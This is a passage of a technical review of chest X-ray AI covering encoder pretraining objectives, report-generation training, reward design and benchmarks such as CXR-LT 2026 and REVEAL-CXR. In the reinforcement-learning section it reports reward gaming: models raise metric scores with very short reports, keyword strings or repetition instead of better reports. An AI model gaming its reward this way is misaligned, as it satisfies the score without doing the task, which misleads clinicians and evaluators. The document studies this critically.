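They then trained a version without the hidden-patch task and compared how well each version outlined structures in the image, a task called segmentation. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is F1 counted in pixels. A score of 1 means that the model's outline and the expert's overlap perfectly, and 0 means that they don't overlap. With a single trained layer on top of the frozen encoder, adding the hidden-patch task raised Dice from 0.36 to 0.53 for pneumothorax and from 0.41 to 0.63 for chest tubes, but only from 0.91 to 0.96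 for whole lungs. Predicting hidden patches therefore seems to matter most for small structures.

RAD-DINO also had a higher mean AUPRC than two encoders trained with text. Across seven findings in VinDr-CXR, it scored 0.528, compared with 0.400 for CheXzero and 0.513 for MRM, which learned from both hidden patches and reports. CheXzero and MRM were better at detecting an enlarged heart, which reports describe often and clearly. RAD-DINO's largest gains over both were in tuberculosis and pulmonary fibrosis, each mentioned in under 1% of MIMIC-CXR reports.

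Much of RAD-DINO's advantage could come from its larger and more varied training set. When Pérez-García and colleagues trained it on about as many images as MRM, the two performed about equally well. When used to supply features to a report-writing model, a version of RAD-DINO trained only on MIMIC-CXR still beat BioViL-T, a text-trained encoder with the same source of images and nearly the same input size. But their architectures differ, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

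RAD-DINO's features also retain information that reports rarely mention. On 60,100 MIMIC-CXR images with no reported findings, a simple classifier identified the patient's sex with 99.6% accuracy from RAD-DINO's features, 86.0% from those of BiomedCLIP (trained on figures and captions from medical articles) and 75.1% from those of BioViL-T. RAD-DINO also came first on age and body mass index. This supports the argument that training on text discards detail, but keeping that detail also has a drawback, since a classifier could use sex or age as a shortcut.

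### Learning from expert labels

An encoder can learn directly from labels which differences matter, but each dataset has its own list of labels. In *Foundation Ark*, Ma, Pang and colleagues (2023) avoided merging these lists by giving each dataset its own output layer on top of a shared encoder. The model trains on one dataset at a time, using that dataset's output layer, and returns to the first dataset after the last. The researchers also tried mixing all the datasets in each batch, but the model hardly converged.

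A network that learns datasets in turn tends to forget the earlier ones, so Ark goes through them repeatedly. It also has a teacher network, which averages the student network's parameters after each dataset, and an additional loss keeps the student's features close to the teacher's. Ark's larger successor, Ark+, published in *Nature* in 2025, follows the same approach. Ma, Pang and colleagues stress that nobody has to consolidate the labels by hand.

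The 2023 version of Ark was trained on 704,363 radiographs. After fine-tuning, it scored 95.1 out of 100 on VinDr-CXR, compared with 91.7 for an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden pixels in 926,028 radiographs. On ChestX-ray14, both scored 83.0. Ark had already been trained on the training labels of both datasets, though not on their test images, so these results measure the value of labels from the same source more than transfer to a new hospital.

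UniCL treats labels as text. The label "pneumothorax" becomes a short phrase, and any image and phrase in the batch that share a label count as a match. In the batch of three, the second report would become a correct answer, and the loss would be the average of −ln 0.548 and −ln 0.449, or 0.70. The lowest possible loss with two correct answers is ln 2, about 0.69, so training would barely change the model instead of pushing the pneumothorax report away. This only works if the labels are right. Unlike Ark, which uses separate output layers, a model trained with UniCL can still classify images from a typed phrase. MedImageInsight, an encoder for 14 kinds of medical image, uses this objective.

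### Eight encoders on the same tasks

In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) compared six medical encoders with two general-purpose ones, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. They also trained SegFormer, a smaller segmentation network, from scratch on each task as a supervised baseline.

For pneumothorax, the researchers used the public SIIM-ACR dataset, with 2,379 positive and 2,379 negative images for classification and only positive images for segmentation. For the heart, they used 5,000 PA images from their own institution, half of them with cardiomegaly. Software drew the reference outlines of the heart, so the heart segmentation test measures agreement with another program. The table gives the score with linear probing (a frozen encoder), followed by the score after fine-tuning.

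| Encoder | Training | Input width (pixels) | Pneumothorax AUROC | Cardiomegaly AUROC | Pneumothorax Dice | Heart Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | Labels | 768 | 0.964 / 0.965 | 0.939 / 0.940 | 0.433 / 0.434 | 0.909 / 0.908 |
| MedImageInsight | Text and labels | 480 | 0.958 / 0.959 | 0.945 / 0.937 | 0.409 / 0.476 | 0.930 / 0.961 |
| CheXagent | Text | 512 | 0.954 / 0.958 | 0.940 / 0.939 | 0.388 / 0.435 | 0.903 / 0.955 |
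| RAD-DINO | Images | 518 | 0.915 / 0.924 | 0.922 / 0.929 | 0.410 / 0.452 | 0.942 / 0.957 |
| MedSigLIP | Text | 448 | 0.913 / 0.916 | 0.932 / 0.933 | 0.316 / 0.405 | 0.904 / 0.954 |
| BiomedCLIP | Text | 224 | 0.877 / 0.879 | 0.892 / 0.908 | 0.219 / 0.254 | 0.913 / 0.947 |
| SigLIP2 (general) | Text | 512 | 0.871 / 0.895 | 0.866 / 0.919 | 0.308 / 0.426 | 0.890 / 0.958 |
| DINOv2 (general) | Images | 224 | 0.870 / 0.869 | 0.842 / 0.872 | 0.242 / 0.321 | 0.890 / 0.954 |
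| SegFormer (baseline) | Task labels only | 512 | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.478 | 0.961 |

Li and colleagues count RAD-DINO and Ark+ among the best encoders and conclude that developers don't need to align images with text if they plan to adapt the encoder to a task. The scores support that conclusion, but the two models have different strengths. Ark+ had the highest AUROC for pneumothorax but, after fine-tuning, the lowest Dice for the heart. RAD-DINO ranked in the middle for classification and had the best heart outlines of any frozen encoder. Training with text did not prevent good results here, since MedImageInsight and CheXagent, which were both trained that way, also did well.

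The medical encoders classified images better than the general-purpose ones when frozen. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap, raising SigLIP2's score on cardiomegaly from 0.866 to 0.919. SegFormer, which had no pretraining on radiographs, matched the best encoder at segmenting the heart and had the highest Dice for pneumothorax. A team with thousands of outlined images may therefore gain little from using a foundation model for segmentation.

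These comparisons have limits. The encoders differ in training data, size, architecture and input width, so differences in score can't be attributed to the training objective alone. CheXagent's pretraining included the SIIM-ACR data. With only five rounds of cross-validation, the statistical tests could miss real differences. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoders at a very low learning rate (10⁻⁷), which preserves what the encoders learned in pretraining but may have kept some from reaching their best performance.

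#### Chest tubes as a shortcut

Doctors treat many pneumothoraces by inserting a chest tube to drain the air. In the SIIM-ACR classification set, 74% of the images with a pneumothorax show a tube, compared with 11% of those without. A program that classified images only by whether they show a tube would have a sensitivity of 74%, a specificity of 89% and an AUROC of 0.81, compared with an AUROC of 0.87 for the worst encoder in the table.

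Li and colleagues tested whether the models relied on visible tubes by looking at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces. With frozen encoders, sensitivity was between 84% and 97% when the image showed a tube, and between 44% and 58% when it didn't. Fine-tuning raised MedImageInsight's sensitivity on images without a tube to 72%, but most models stayed near or below 50%. SegFormer, which had no pretraining on radiographs, had a sensitivity of 91% with a tube and 46% without, so the shortcut can arise from the task's own training images.

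Li and colleagues describe the results without a tube as no better than guessing, but a sensitivity of 50% is equivalent to guessing only if the models also flagged half of the negative images, and they don't report that rate for this group. The drop is still serious for patients, because a tube usually means somebody has already found the pneumothorax. The models therefore did worst on the cases where an alert would be most useful.

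The chest tube gave no such help with segmentation, because a model has to find the edge of the lung to outline a pneumothorax. No model had a Dice score above 0.31 on small pneumothoraces, with or without a tube.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* compares the objectives more cleanly, because it trains the same network from the same starting point on 121,135 MIMIC-CXR radiographs and changes only the objective. With the smaller of two network sizes, matching images with reports gave the highest mean AUROC over 14 findings (0.825), followed by training on labels (0.797). Self-distillation and hidden-patch reconstruction came next. Image-image contrastive learning, which teaches the encoder to recognize two altered copies of the same radiograph, scored lowest (0.734).

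This result is compatible with the success of RAD-DINO, which had the highest mean AUROC (0.794) among 18 public encoders in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*. The test labels in MIMIC-CXR come from reports, which favors encoders trained on reports or on labels extracted from them. The training runs also processed only about 10 million images, compared with 38 million for RAD-DINO. In addition, image-only training can use radiographs that have no report.

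The researchers also found that label-trained models gave much less consistent search results after retraining than models trained with other objectives. They trained several models with each objective, using different random seeds, and compared the ten radiographs that two models with the same objective ranked as most similar to a given image. On average, two label-trained models shared fewer than one of the ten, compared with nearly six for models trained by self-distillation and between six and seven for those trained with reports. A hospital that uses a label-trained encoder to search for similar past cases would therefore get almost entirely different results after retraining it, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

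How developers fine-tune an encoder can matter as much as how they pretrain it. *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It ...?* (Seelaboyina and Khan, November 2026) compares EVA-X-S, a chest encoder with 22 million parameters, with an ensemble that averages the predictions of five networks with 217 million parameters in total. EVA-X-S had learned to fill in hidden patches of about 520,000 radiographs, while the five networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled everyday photographs. On ChestX-ray14, EVA-X-S had an AUROC of 0.828 and the ensemble 0.814, and the ensemble took almost eight times as long per image.

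When Seelaboyina and Khan fine-tuned EVA-X-S with the settings they had chosen for the ensemble, its AUROC fell to 0.798, below the ensemble's. The settings made for EVA-X-S change the early layers more slowly than the later ones, which may protect what the encoder learned in pretraining. But the two sets of settings also differ in several other ways, and the test doesn't show which difference mattered. Giving the ImageNet networks the EVA-X-S settings, apart from the slower early layers, raised the ensemble's AUROC only to 0.817. A researcher who used the same settings for every model could have found either EVA-X-S or the ensemble better, depending on the settings.

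The test used a single dataset, which also supplied some of the unlabeled images used to pretrain EVA-X-S. The 0.014 advantage is therefore weak evidence about performance at another hospital.

### Image resolution

Most encoders accept only images of a fixed size, often smaller than the 512 pixels of the standard TAIX-Ray files. When a chest image 43 cm wide is reduced to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers about 1.9 mm. A central venous catheter, roughly 2 mm wide, is then about one pixel across and blends with the tissue beside it, while an enlarged heart remains easy to see.

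A vision transformer then groups the pixels into patches. CheXzero divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches, each covering a square of the chest about 6 cm wide, and represents each patch as one list of numbers. RAD-DINO uses 1,369 patches, each about 1.2 cm wide. Smaller patches also helped in Li and colleagues' comparison, where Ark+ had a Dice of 0.433 for pneumothorax with patches 16 pixels wide and 0.380 with patches 32 pixels wide. Smaller patches take more computing time because each patch exchanges information with every other. Going from 256 patches to 1,369 multiplies the number of exchanges by almost 29.

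The effect is clearest for chest tubes. In Pérez-García and colleagues' tests on CANDID-PTX, a dataset from New Zealand, RAD-DINO detected them with an AUPRC of 0.908, compared with 0.429 for CheXzero and 0.582 for MRM, which used images 448 pixels wide. RAD-DINO performed somewhat worse at 224 pixels but still did better than the encoders trained only to match images with text. Resolution therefore explains part of its lead, and the training objective or data must explain the rest.

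Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, compared input resolutions on 816,183 radiographs from seven datasets, using networks pretrained on everyday images. Increasing the resolution from 224 to 512 pixels raised the AUROC in adults by a median of about one percentage point. The gain was largest for small, local findings and those that depend on a sharp boundary, and close to zero for large structures, so an average over all findings can hide most of the benefit. Higher resolution made no consistent difference in the one dataset of children.

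Increasing image resolution to 1,024 pixels significantly improved performance in only 2 of 15 comparisons, while training typically took almost five times as long. Some models got worse, including one that fell by 7.9 percentage points. Higher resolution is only useful if the network can adapt to it and the labels depend on the extra detail.

Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *RadJEPA*, report a result that seems to go against the case for higher resolution. Their encoder learns from images alone by predicting the features of one region from those of another. Reports generated from its features, using images only 224 pixels wide, had an F1 of 0.326 over 14 categories on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.320 for RAD-DINO at 518 pixels. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two are best regarded as equal. The 14 categories include many large findings, and "support devices" counts as correct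 even if the report gets the position of a tube wrong. Khan and colleagues could not run the chest tube test because CANDID-PTX was no longer publicly available, so it remains unclear whether their encoder can detect thin structures at 224 pixels.

### Which objective suits which task

Training with text suits a model that has to recognize findings from a typed phrase, because neither self-distillation nor Ark's output layers connect images with words. UniCL and the methods of MedKLIP and MAVL are most useful when many reports describe the same few findings, because plain InfoNCE produces the most false negatives in that case.

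For a fixed list of common findings, the evidence favors training on labels or reports over training on images alone, if the developer has enough good labels. Ark+ is the strongest example. Self-distillation with hidden patches is better suited to outlining structures, to thin objects such as tubes, and to findings that reports seldom mention. It should use images about 500 pixels wide. A team that already has thousands of expert outlines should also train an ordinary segmentation network before assuming that a foundation model will do better. Label training is the weakest option for searching an archive for similar cases, because the results depend heavily on the random seed.

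## How report-writing models are trained

Developers build a report-writing model by connecting an image encoder to a language model and training the two on radiographs paired with their reports. The standard method trains the model to predict the next word in the radiologist's report, which doesn't directly train it to describe the image correctly.

### From image features to words

A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. An encoder's features are also lists of numbers, but a small network, the adapter, has to convert them before the language model can use them. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research India, describes a typical design. The encoder has 400 million parameters, the language model has 3.8 billion, and the adapter has only two layers. In its original form, the encoder divides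 an image 224 pixels wide into 256 patches. If each patch becomes one token, the radiograph adds 256 tokens to the language model's input.

Ranjit and colleagues first trained the encoder to match images with reports. They then froze the encoder and the language model and trained the adapter. Finally, they fine-tuned the language model with LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small additional matrices.

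A model's input can include much of what a radiologist would have. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, combine the instruction, the indication, the current images and up to two earlier examinations with their reports into one sequence of tokens. They had to limit each case to two or three images because images take up a lot of computing capacity.

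The model then writes the report one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and adds one token, usually the most probable, to the text. It repeats this with the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end of the report.

### What cross-entropy rewards

During training, the software checks how much probability the model gave to each word that the radiologist actually wrote. For a report of T tokens, the cross-entropy loss is:

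$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the whole input, y_t is the t-th token of the radiologist's report, y_{<t} is the text before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1.

Suppose the radiologist wrote "small pneumothorax", and each word is one token. The model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 and "small" only 0.05. After "small", it gives "pneumothorax" a probability of 0.98. The loss is (3.00 + 0.02) / 2, or 1.51. If another model gives 0.90 to "tiny" instead of "no", with everything else unchanged, its loss is also 1.51. When generating reports, the first model would write "no pneumothorax" and the second "tiny pneumothorax". Reporting no pneumothorax could harm the patient, but the two losses are equal because they depend only on the probabilities given to the radiologist's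 words.

In a longer report, the mistake has little effect on the average loss. If the report has 60 tokens, the wrong first word adds 0.050. Raising the probability of each of the other 59 tokens from 0.80 to 0.85, for instance by predicting stock phrases better, would lower the average loss by more (0.060).

Most stock phrases in reports describe normal findings. If 95% of reports contain "no pneumothorax" and 5% contain "small pneumothorax", a model can learn these frequencies without using the image and reach an average loss of 0.20 on the first word, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each word a probability of one half. Using the image can lower the loss by at most another 0.20. Even a model that uses the image may leave a possible finding out of its report. An image that raises the probability of "small" from 5% to 40% should worry a doctor, but a model that always picks the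 most likely word will still write "no pneumothorax".

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, tested how well a stock normal report scores when it is used for every patient. They took the most common normal findings section from the MIMIC-CXR training reports, dropped one sentence, and used it as the report for every test image. A language model then counted the clinically significant errors against the radiologist's report. The fixed text averaged 2.53 errors per report. Only three of ten chest X-ray models made significantly fewer errors, and the best averaged 2.08. The test is slightly unfair to the models, because leaving out a change such as "new" could count as an error even though none of them received earlier images.

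### Comparisons with images the model never saw

When a training report includes the phrase "new from prior exam" but the input contains only the current image, the model has no evidence for "new". The loss still penalizes it for giving the word a low probability, so it learns to predict the comparison that usually accompanies similar images. Kang and colleagues show an example, a draft that describes a moderate right pneumothorax as new although the model had no earlier image.

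A question such as "Has the effusion grown?" can cause the same problem because it implies that there is an earlier image to compare. In the training reports, similar wording is usually followed by "increased", "unchanged" or "decreased", and rarely by a statement that no earlier image is available. The model therefore gives one of the usual answers even without an earlier image.

Report-writing models can refer to earlier examinations that they have not received. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) described this problem. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of generated reports did this. Deleting sentences about earlier examinations from the training reports cut these references by 99.8%, but the F1 for findings fell by 4.0%, perhaps because the deleted sentences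 also described current findings.

*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) trains a model to prefer reports without invented comparisons to earlier exams. To count these comparisons, the researchers searched for 43 word fragments, such as "unchanged" and "worse". The search found 0.76 references to earlier exams per report, while radiologists found 0.63. The search may overcount partly because one of the fragments, "lower", also appears in "right lower lobe".

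Kang and colleagues supplied the missing context instead of deleting the comparisons. Their models made 12.2% fewer unfounded comparisons in findings and 18.0% fewer in impressions. Deletion achieved a much larger reduction, though the two studies counted differently. But a model that receives the earlier examination can also make correct comparisons, which deletion rules out.

### Scoring whole reports: UniRG-CXR

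Reinforcement learning lets developers score a finished report instead of each word. The model writes several drafts for the same image, a program gives each draft a score (the reward), and training makes drafts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the image shows a pneumothorax, a suitable reward can penalize "no pneumothorax" far more than "tiny pneumothorax".

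Training on a poorly chosen reward can raise the score without improving the reports. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the clinical terms in a draft, and the relations between them, match those in the radiologist's report. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using it as the only reward improved no other measure and made the reports very short. *REVA-PO* (2026) shows that incoherent strings of common medical keywords can score higher than a readable report. Training on GREEN, which divides the matched findings by the matched findings plus the significant errors, had the opposite effect on length. Corbière and colleagues report that it produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

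Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, therefore combined several measures to train UniRG-CXR, a Microsoft model with about 8 billion parameters. They began with ordinary cross-entropy training. For the reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 drafts per case, and the first reward was:

$$R_1 = 0.370\,B + 0.253\,S + 0.377\,G$$

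B is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the words in the two reports. S is SembScore, which compares the labels for 14 findings that software extracts from each report, and G is RadGraph-F1. The weights come from RadCliQ, a composite measure developed to agree with radiologists' judgments. In a second round, Liu and colleagues added 1/(n + 1) to the reward with a weight of 0.5, where n is the number of errors a language model finds in the draft. They also penalized the model for moving too far from its first-round behavior. The paper also lists BLEU, a rule-based measure of word overlap, as a reward but gives no weight for it.

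Correcting an error raises the error term more when the draft has few errors. Removing the only error raises it from 0.5 to 1, while going from four errors to three raises it from 0.20 to 0.25. The reward is closer to clinical importance than cross-entropy is, but it doesn't measure severity, because the error term counts a missed pneumothorax the same as any other mistake.

Microsoft's *UniRG* describes a research prototype, not validated for clinical use, that was trained on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, ReXGradient and IU-Xray. The paper reports a total of over 560,000 studies of 226,000 patients from more than 80 institutions. The data is less varied than the number of institutions suggests, because roughly three quarters of the studies came from Boston and Stanford. Nearly all the institutions contributed through ReXGradient, which supplied 140,000 training studies.

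Liu and colleagues tested the stages separately on MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the reciprocal of RadCliQ, so higher is better.

| Training | 1/RadCliQ | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.625 | 0.102 |
| Cross-entropy only | 0.962 | 0.236 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.950 | 0.198 |
| Cross-entropy, then reinforcement learning | 1.110 | 0.267 |

Reinforcement learning alone did not beat cross-entropy. Combining the two did, but the combined method also trained for five passes through the data instead of three, which may explain some of its lead. Compared with the full method, using a single reward in one round lowered the score by 11.4%, using the combined reward in one round lowered it by 4.9%, and keeping both rounds but dropping the penalty for moving too far lowered it by 2.4%.

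*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) also reports better results with two rounds. Rewarding clinical F1 first and word overlap second gave an F1 of 0.516, compared with 0.510 for rewarding both from the start. The F1 difference is tiny, but the two-round model also had better word overlap.

### Thresholds and measurements: CARE-X

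Ranjit and colleagues set out to fix another limitation of written reports, which better rewards don't address. With a classifier, a hospital can choose a different threshold for each department, but a written report gives only a conclusion, such as "no pneumothorax". The reader can't tell whether the model's estimated probability of a pneumothorax was 1% or 40%, and has no threshold to adjust.

The problem is less absolute than Ranjit and colleagues suggest. A developer who can see the model's token probabilities can ask it a yes-or-no question and use the probability of "yes" as a score. This is harder with a free-text report, which can express a finding in many ways or leave it out. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) partly solves this with a setting that makes the whole report more cautious or more inclusive, but it doesn't give each finding its own threshold.

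CARE-X has additional output components, or heads, connected to the last layer of the language model. One scores whether an abnormality is present, another scores whether a tube or line is in the wrong place, and a third draws boxes around findings. Ranjit and colleagues trained them together with the text output on about 5 million examples. The two scoring heads use focal loss, which prevents easy normal cases from dominating the training as they do with cross-entropy. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and uses a constant to balance positives against negatives. The multiplier leaves a routine negative with p = 0.95 only 0.25% of its weight, while a missed positive with p = 0.05 keeps 90%.

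On questions about abnormalities in MIMIC-CXR images, CARE-X's written answers had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 69.3%. With the scoring head, sensitivity was 94.3% and specificity 65.6% at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 85.5% and 81.3% at a threshold of 0.6. The head was no more accurate overall, but it let the user adjust the balance between missed cases and false alarms. The written answers also had a higher F1 when the model was trained with the heads (0.913) than without them (0.895).

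Ranjit and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, with BERTScore, RadGraph and GREEN as rewards for reports and a right-or-wrong reward for questions. Accuracy on the ReXVQA questions rose from 90.8% to 94.0%, compared with 88.0% for the best competing model. Accuracy on questions about geometry fell slightly, from 76.0% to 74.9%, possibly because nearly right answers earned no reward.

#### Measuring instead of estimating

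A model that predicts words can only estimate the cardiothoracic ratio, not measure it. Ranjit and colleagues gave measuring tools to a separate general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-4B, rather than to CARE-X. The model requests the widths of the heart and chest, software computes them from organ outlines, and another tool calculates the ratio. The cutoff for an enlarged heart is 0.50 on a PA image and 0.55 on an AP image.

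With the tools, F1 rose by an average of 43.6 percentage points across five conditions, and from 74.6% to 96.0% for an enlarged heart. These gains are much weaker evidence than they appear, because the correct answers came from the same measuring method and cutoffs that the tools use. The test therefore mainly shows that the model can operate the tools and read the result. It sometimes misread the result, for example by treating a ratio of 0.51 as above 0.55. One of the five conditions also had only seven test images. Without tools but with the organs outlined on the image, CARE-X reached 92.2% for an enlarged heart.

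A fairer test used 122 patients from Narayana Health, a hospital network in India, with enlarged aortas or other abnormalities confirmed by CT. The tools raised the model's detection rate from 79.5% to 94.3%. But every patient had an abnormality, so a program that always answered "enlarged" would have scored 100%.

### Do the gains hold outside the reward?

Models trained to raise their RadCliQ or GREEN scores usually do, so higher scores alone are weak evidence of better reports. Better evidence would come from measures that were not part of the reward and from hospitals that supplied no training data.

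Ranjit and colleagues cite CARE-X's scores on *CRIMSON* (2026), a measure that weights errors by clinical severity and was not used in training. CARE-X scored higher than three competing models on all four test sets, with 0.236 on MIMIC-CXR against 0.170 for the next best. However, they computed the measure only for the final model, so the scores can't show whether reinforcement learning improved it.

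Three other measures that are not part of CARE-X's reward make that comparison possible. RaTEScore compares medical terms and allows for synonyms. The table shows each score before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test set | RaTEScore | BLEU | SembScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.584 / 0.607 | 0.234 / 0.262 | 0.439 / 0.468 |
| IU-Xray | 0.589 / 0.702 | 0.214 / 0.272 | 0.521 / 0.653 |
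| CheXpert Plus | 0.541 / 0.579 | 0.163 / 0.205 | 0.448 / 0.418 |
| ReXGradient | 0.618 / 0.653 | 0.295 / 0.300 | 0.536 / 0.563 |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose, so the model's improvement extended beyond the particular measures in its reward. SembScore, the measure that compares the findings themselves, did not rise on CheXpert Plus. All three measures use the same radiologist's report for comparison as the reward does, so they would fail to detect the same errors if that report were wrong or incomplete.

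The most useful outside check on UniRG-CXR comes from four radiologists, who rated reports on CheXpert Plus images from 1 to 5. They gave UniRG-CXR 3.92 overall, GPT-5 3.77, and the medical models MedVersa 3.56 and MedGemma 3.41. UniRG-CXR's lead is small, but it is not just an artifact of its training reward. The radiologists found 2.49 errors per report from UniRG-CXR and 2.58 from GPT-5. In one draft, UniRG-CXR wrote "no pneumothorax" for a patient with a chest tube, and a radiologist marked this as a clinically significant false prediction.

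Automatic scoring ranked MedGemma above GPT-5, although the radiologists, who judged different images, preferred GPT-5. On 11,815 studies from US facilities that supplied no training data, the reciprocal RadCliQ (higher is better) was 1.11 for UniRG-CXR, 0.92 for MedGemma and 0.71 for GPT-5. RadCliQ scores may depend partly on how closely a report matches the style of the reference reports, which a general-purpose model is less likely to imitate.

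UniRG-CXR also led on IU-Xray, scoring 2.01 against 1.48 for the next best model, after Liu and colleagues retrained it without that dataset. These are external tests, and the lead is large. But most of the scores were also part of the reward used in training, and the competing models came from other developers and had different training data. Liu and colleagues don't report how UniRG-CXR performed at these hospitals before reinforcement learning.

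CARE-X has even less evidence of this kind. All four of its report test sets, including IU-Xray, come from collections that also supplied training data. A test on 1,047 radiographs from an Indian cardiac intensive care unit used the version from before reinforcement learning and scored findings rather than reports. The images included 54 true cases of pneumothorax. Sensitivity was 83% and specificity was 75%, which means about 45 correct alarms and 248 false ones. The adjustable threshold is useful at a new hospital, but it is still unknown whether reinforcement learning improves either model's reports there.

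## Benchmarks and what their scores measure

A benchmark consists of test images, a reference answer for each image and a rule for scoring a model's answers. The reference answers can come from radiologists who look at the images, from the original reports, or from software that processes the reports. A high score means that the model's answers agree with the reference answers, which can misdescribe the image.

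### Classifying findings: CXR-LT 2026

A few findings are common on chest radiographs and many others are rare, a pattern that researchers call a long-tailed distribution. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition about this problem, with over 145,000 images from PadChest and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One task covers 30 categories with training labels, including "normal", pleural effusion and free air in the abdomen. The other covers six findings whose labels the organizers withheld: enlarged lymph nodes, bullae (large air pockets in the lung), goiter, infarction, low bone density and scoliosis.

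Software produced the training labels for 142,928 PadChest images. The 1,400 test images for the known categories come from PadChest-GR, where radiologists checked findings from the reports against the images. The test labels are therefore more reliable than labels from software alone, but because the process started from the reports, a finding that the original radiologist overlooked could easily still be missing.

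The organizers ranked teams by mean average precision (mAP). For each finding, the scoring software sorts the images by the model's score, calculates the precision at each positive image, and averages these precisions. If the only two positive images rank first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. mAP is the mean over all findings, so rare findings have the same weight as common ones. The table shows selected results from the organizers' shorter paper, *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

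| Task and place | mAP | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known categories, 1st | 0.585 | 0.926 | 0.352 |
| Known categories, 3rd | 0.460 | 0.883 | 0.450 |
| Known categories, 4th | 0.430 | 0.875 | 0.248 |
| Known categories, 10th | 0.058 | 0.500 | 0.034 |
| Unseen findings, 1st | 0.432 | 0.807 | 0.118 |
| Unseen findings, 2nd | 0.311 | 0.671 | 0.203 |
| Unseen findings, tied last | 0.169 | 0.503 | 0.230 |

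The winner's AUROC of 0.926 looks much better than its mAP of 0.585. If a finding appears in 14 of the 1,400 test images, an AUROC of 0.93 means that a positive image outranks 93% of the negative ones on average, so about 97 negative images rank above it. A doctor who reviewed the images in ranked order would see many false alarms before reaching most of the real cases.

F1 is misleading here because the organizers used a threshold of 0.5 for every model. On the unseen findings, the teams tied for last place had a higher F1 than the winner, although their AUROC was at chance. A program that marked all six findings as present in every image would also have an F1 of about 0.23, mostly because 71% of the test images show scoliosis.

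The results only partly support foundation models. For the known categories, the winning team fine-tuned an ordinary image network, ConvNeXt V2, and adjusted the training to favor rare findings. The fourth-place team fine-tuned Ark+. In the shorter paper, Dong and colleagues suggest that the winner succeeded in both tasks because of pretraining on images and text. The longer paper supports this only for the unseen findings, where the team used a CLIP-style model and text descriptions of each finding. The ranking also compares complete systems, so it can't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the training method or of averaging several models.

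Even the winning system was sensitive to small changes in the images. When the organizers rescaled and shifted the images by 10% and added noise to some, its mAP on the known categories fell from 0.585 to 0.529. All teams scored lower on rarer findings.

#### The second hospital

The competition's second center, the NIH, supplied only 79 test images, all for the unseen findings, although the competition is described as multi-center. Two radiologists reviewed 159 candidate images to select these 79. They agreed on a target finding in 30, and a third radiologist confirmed 49 of the 53 on which they disagreed.

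Every team had a higher mAP on the NIH images than on the PadChest-GR images. Dong and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the models transfer well. The selection of NIH images may have favored clear examples, and the mix of findings was very different, with scoliosis in 35% of the NIH images and 80% of the PadChest-GR images. Only one NIH image shows low bone density. If a model ranks that image second instead of first, the average precision for that finding drops from 1 to 0.5, and the mAP over all six findings drops by 0.083.

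### A panel of radiologists: REVEAL-CXR

*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes REVEAL-CXR, a benchmark from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The researchers started with 13,735 studies that had never been public. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and a smaller language model matched them to 12 labels. The researchers then chose 1,000 studies for review by 17 chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries. The radiologists judged the images with the suggested labels but without the reports.

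Three radiologists independently reviewed the suggested labels for each of 1,000 studies and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". Wei and colleagues kept only the 381 studies where at least two radiologists chose "agree all". From these they selected 200, giving priority to less common findings and to studies with several findings. They released 100 and reserved the other 100 for the RSNA to test models.

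The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for hiatal hernia but only 0.48 for airspace opacity, the most common finding in the benchmark. They compared each radiologist with a majority vote that included that radiologist, so agreement between two independent readers would probably be lower.

REVEAL-CXR uses studies that radiologists agreed on, which makes its reference labels more trustworthy but leaves out many ambiguous images. Every study has at least one of the 12 findings, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model wrongly reports a finding on a normal chest. With 100 studies, a model accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%. The benchmark is therefore better suited to exposing large weaknesses than to ranking similar models.

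### Questions written from reports: ReXVQA

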